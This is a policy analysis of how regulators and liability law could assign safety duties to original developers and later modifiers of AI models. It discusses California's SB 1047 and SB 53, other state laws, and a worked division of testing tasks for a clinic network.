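Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating modifiers directly, making original developers responsible for limiting the risks of modification, and relying on guidance and ordinary liability law.

Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against the person who made a model dangerous. It would also let well-meaning modifiers know what they must do. The strongest objection is that there are too many modifiers for any authority to supervise. Williams and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others. By September 2026, it hosted more than 3 million. The cost of compliance would also fall hardest on small firms, and many modifiers lack the information they would need to assess the risks.

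Original developers are fewer than modifiers and usually have more money and expertise. They could test likely modifications, build in a margin of safety and warn users about risky changes. For closed models, they could also screen customers or restrict fine-tuning. Many already do some of this. But most of these controls do not work once the weights are public, and nobody can foresee every change. Developers that feared punishment might also forbid useful modifications or monitor their customers too closely.

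Guidance needs no new legislation, and governments can use it to test rules before making them compulsory. Liability law can deal with risks that no legislator predicted. However, people can ignore guidance, and compensation comes only after someone has suffered harm and proved its cause.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance for both developers and modifiers now. When governments regulate developers of powerful models, they should require these developers to consider how others might modify the models. Governments should impose duties on modifiers only if serious risks remain, and then only on those who knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards or have other reasons to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable.

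This is a sensible way to deal with deliberate misuse of the most powerful models, but it does less about accidents. An organization that quantizes a model without testing it does not knowingly weaken anything, and the clinic network's small model would probably not be regulated. For accidental damage, duties would be better divided according to who can foresee the change. Developers can predict that people will use a handful of compressed formats, but not what data a hospital will use for fine-tuning or what decisions it will base on the answers.

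A company that wants to add fuel-saving winglets to an approved aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. The aviation authority examines how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, not just whether they are well made. It checks minor changes less strictly and may require a new certificate for a fundamental redesign. Modifiers of AI models should likewise test the whole altered model, because a change made to save memory can also alter which requests the model refuses. But an authority cannot certify millions of models this way, so formal approval makes sense only for dangerous uses such as medical devices.

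### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that set explicit thresholds for when a modifier counted as a developer. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model with a trillion weights, that many operations is equivalent to training on about 5 trillion tokens.

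Other altered copies generally counted as "derivatives". The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. This duty would have covered quantized copies, because the bill treated changes other than fine-tuning as producing derivatives.

Unlike the Commission's one-third threshold, the bill used a fixed amount and was clearer about who was responsible below that amount. But developers of downloadable models would have had to guard against changes they couldn't control. The bill required only that they take reasonable care, not that they succeed, but it was uncertain how much care a court would expect.

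Compute was also a weak measure of risk. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques studied raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable without coming near the bill's threshold.

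Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Evidence on compression supports that concern, at least for ordinary safety failures, because small models seem to lose more of their refusals than large ones when compressed.

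### What US states have enacted

The state laws that did pass treat modified models in different ways.

| Law | Treatment of modified models |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a new report for a substantially modified version |
| California AB 2013 (2024) | Anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use must publish information about the training data |
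| California AB 316 (2025) | A defendant who modified an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As the legislature first passed it, covered some models distilled from the largest ones |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | As first enacted, treated anyone who deliberately changed a system as a developer if the change created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination |

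SB 53 replaced the vetoed bill but dropped its rule on derivatives. SB 53's duties apply to companies that themselves use, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it does not cover ordinary modifiers. It also does not require the original developer to take reasonable care over copies that other people have altered.

AB 2013 covers much smaller changes. It defines a substantial modification as a new version or update that materially changes how a system works or performs, and gives fine-tuning as an example. A 4-bit version that performed much worse might also qualify. But the law would only require the modifier to describe the training data, not to report any loss of safety.

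Colorado's definition is the closest to a test based on consequences, because it depends on whether the change creates a new risk, however little computing the change takes. A company that compressed a recruitment tool and made it less accurate for women could have become a developer under that definition. The state postponed the law before it took effect.

### Dividing the work for the clinic network

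If duties follow who can foresee and test a change, the work in the clinic example divides as follows:

| Task | Developer | Clinic network |
|---|---|---|
| Test common compressed formats for refusals | Yes | Repeat the test on its own file |
| Check whether unlearned data returns | Yes, before release | Report any personal data that appears |
| Test the effects of fine-tuning on clinical notes | No | Yes |
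| Compare triage errors between patient groups | No | Yes |
| Correct defects | Publish a new version and a notice | Replace its copy and tell the other clinics |
| Keep records | Released versions and test results | Original file, changes and recipients |

Williams and colleagues describe a rule in EU food law that requires every business to know who supplied it with a product and to whom it then supplied that product. The network could keep similar records, so that if the developer later finds a defect, the network can trace every clinic that received the altered model.

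Data-protection and medical-device law already require much of what is in the network's column. The duties in the developer's column have less legal support. Data-protection law gives the developer a reason to check for the named person's data, but if the developer released the model under an open-source license, the AI Act does not require it to give the network any safety results before December 2027. After that date, the network could cite the rule on written agreements, if it can get the developer to sign one.
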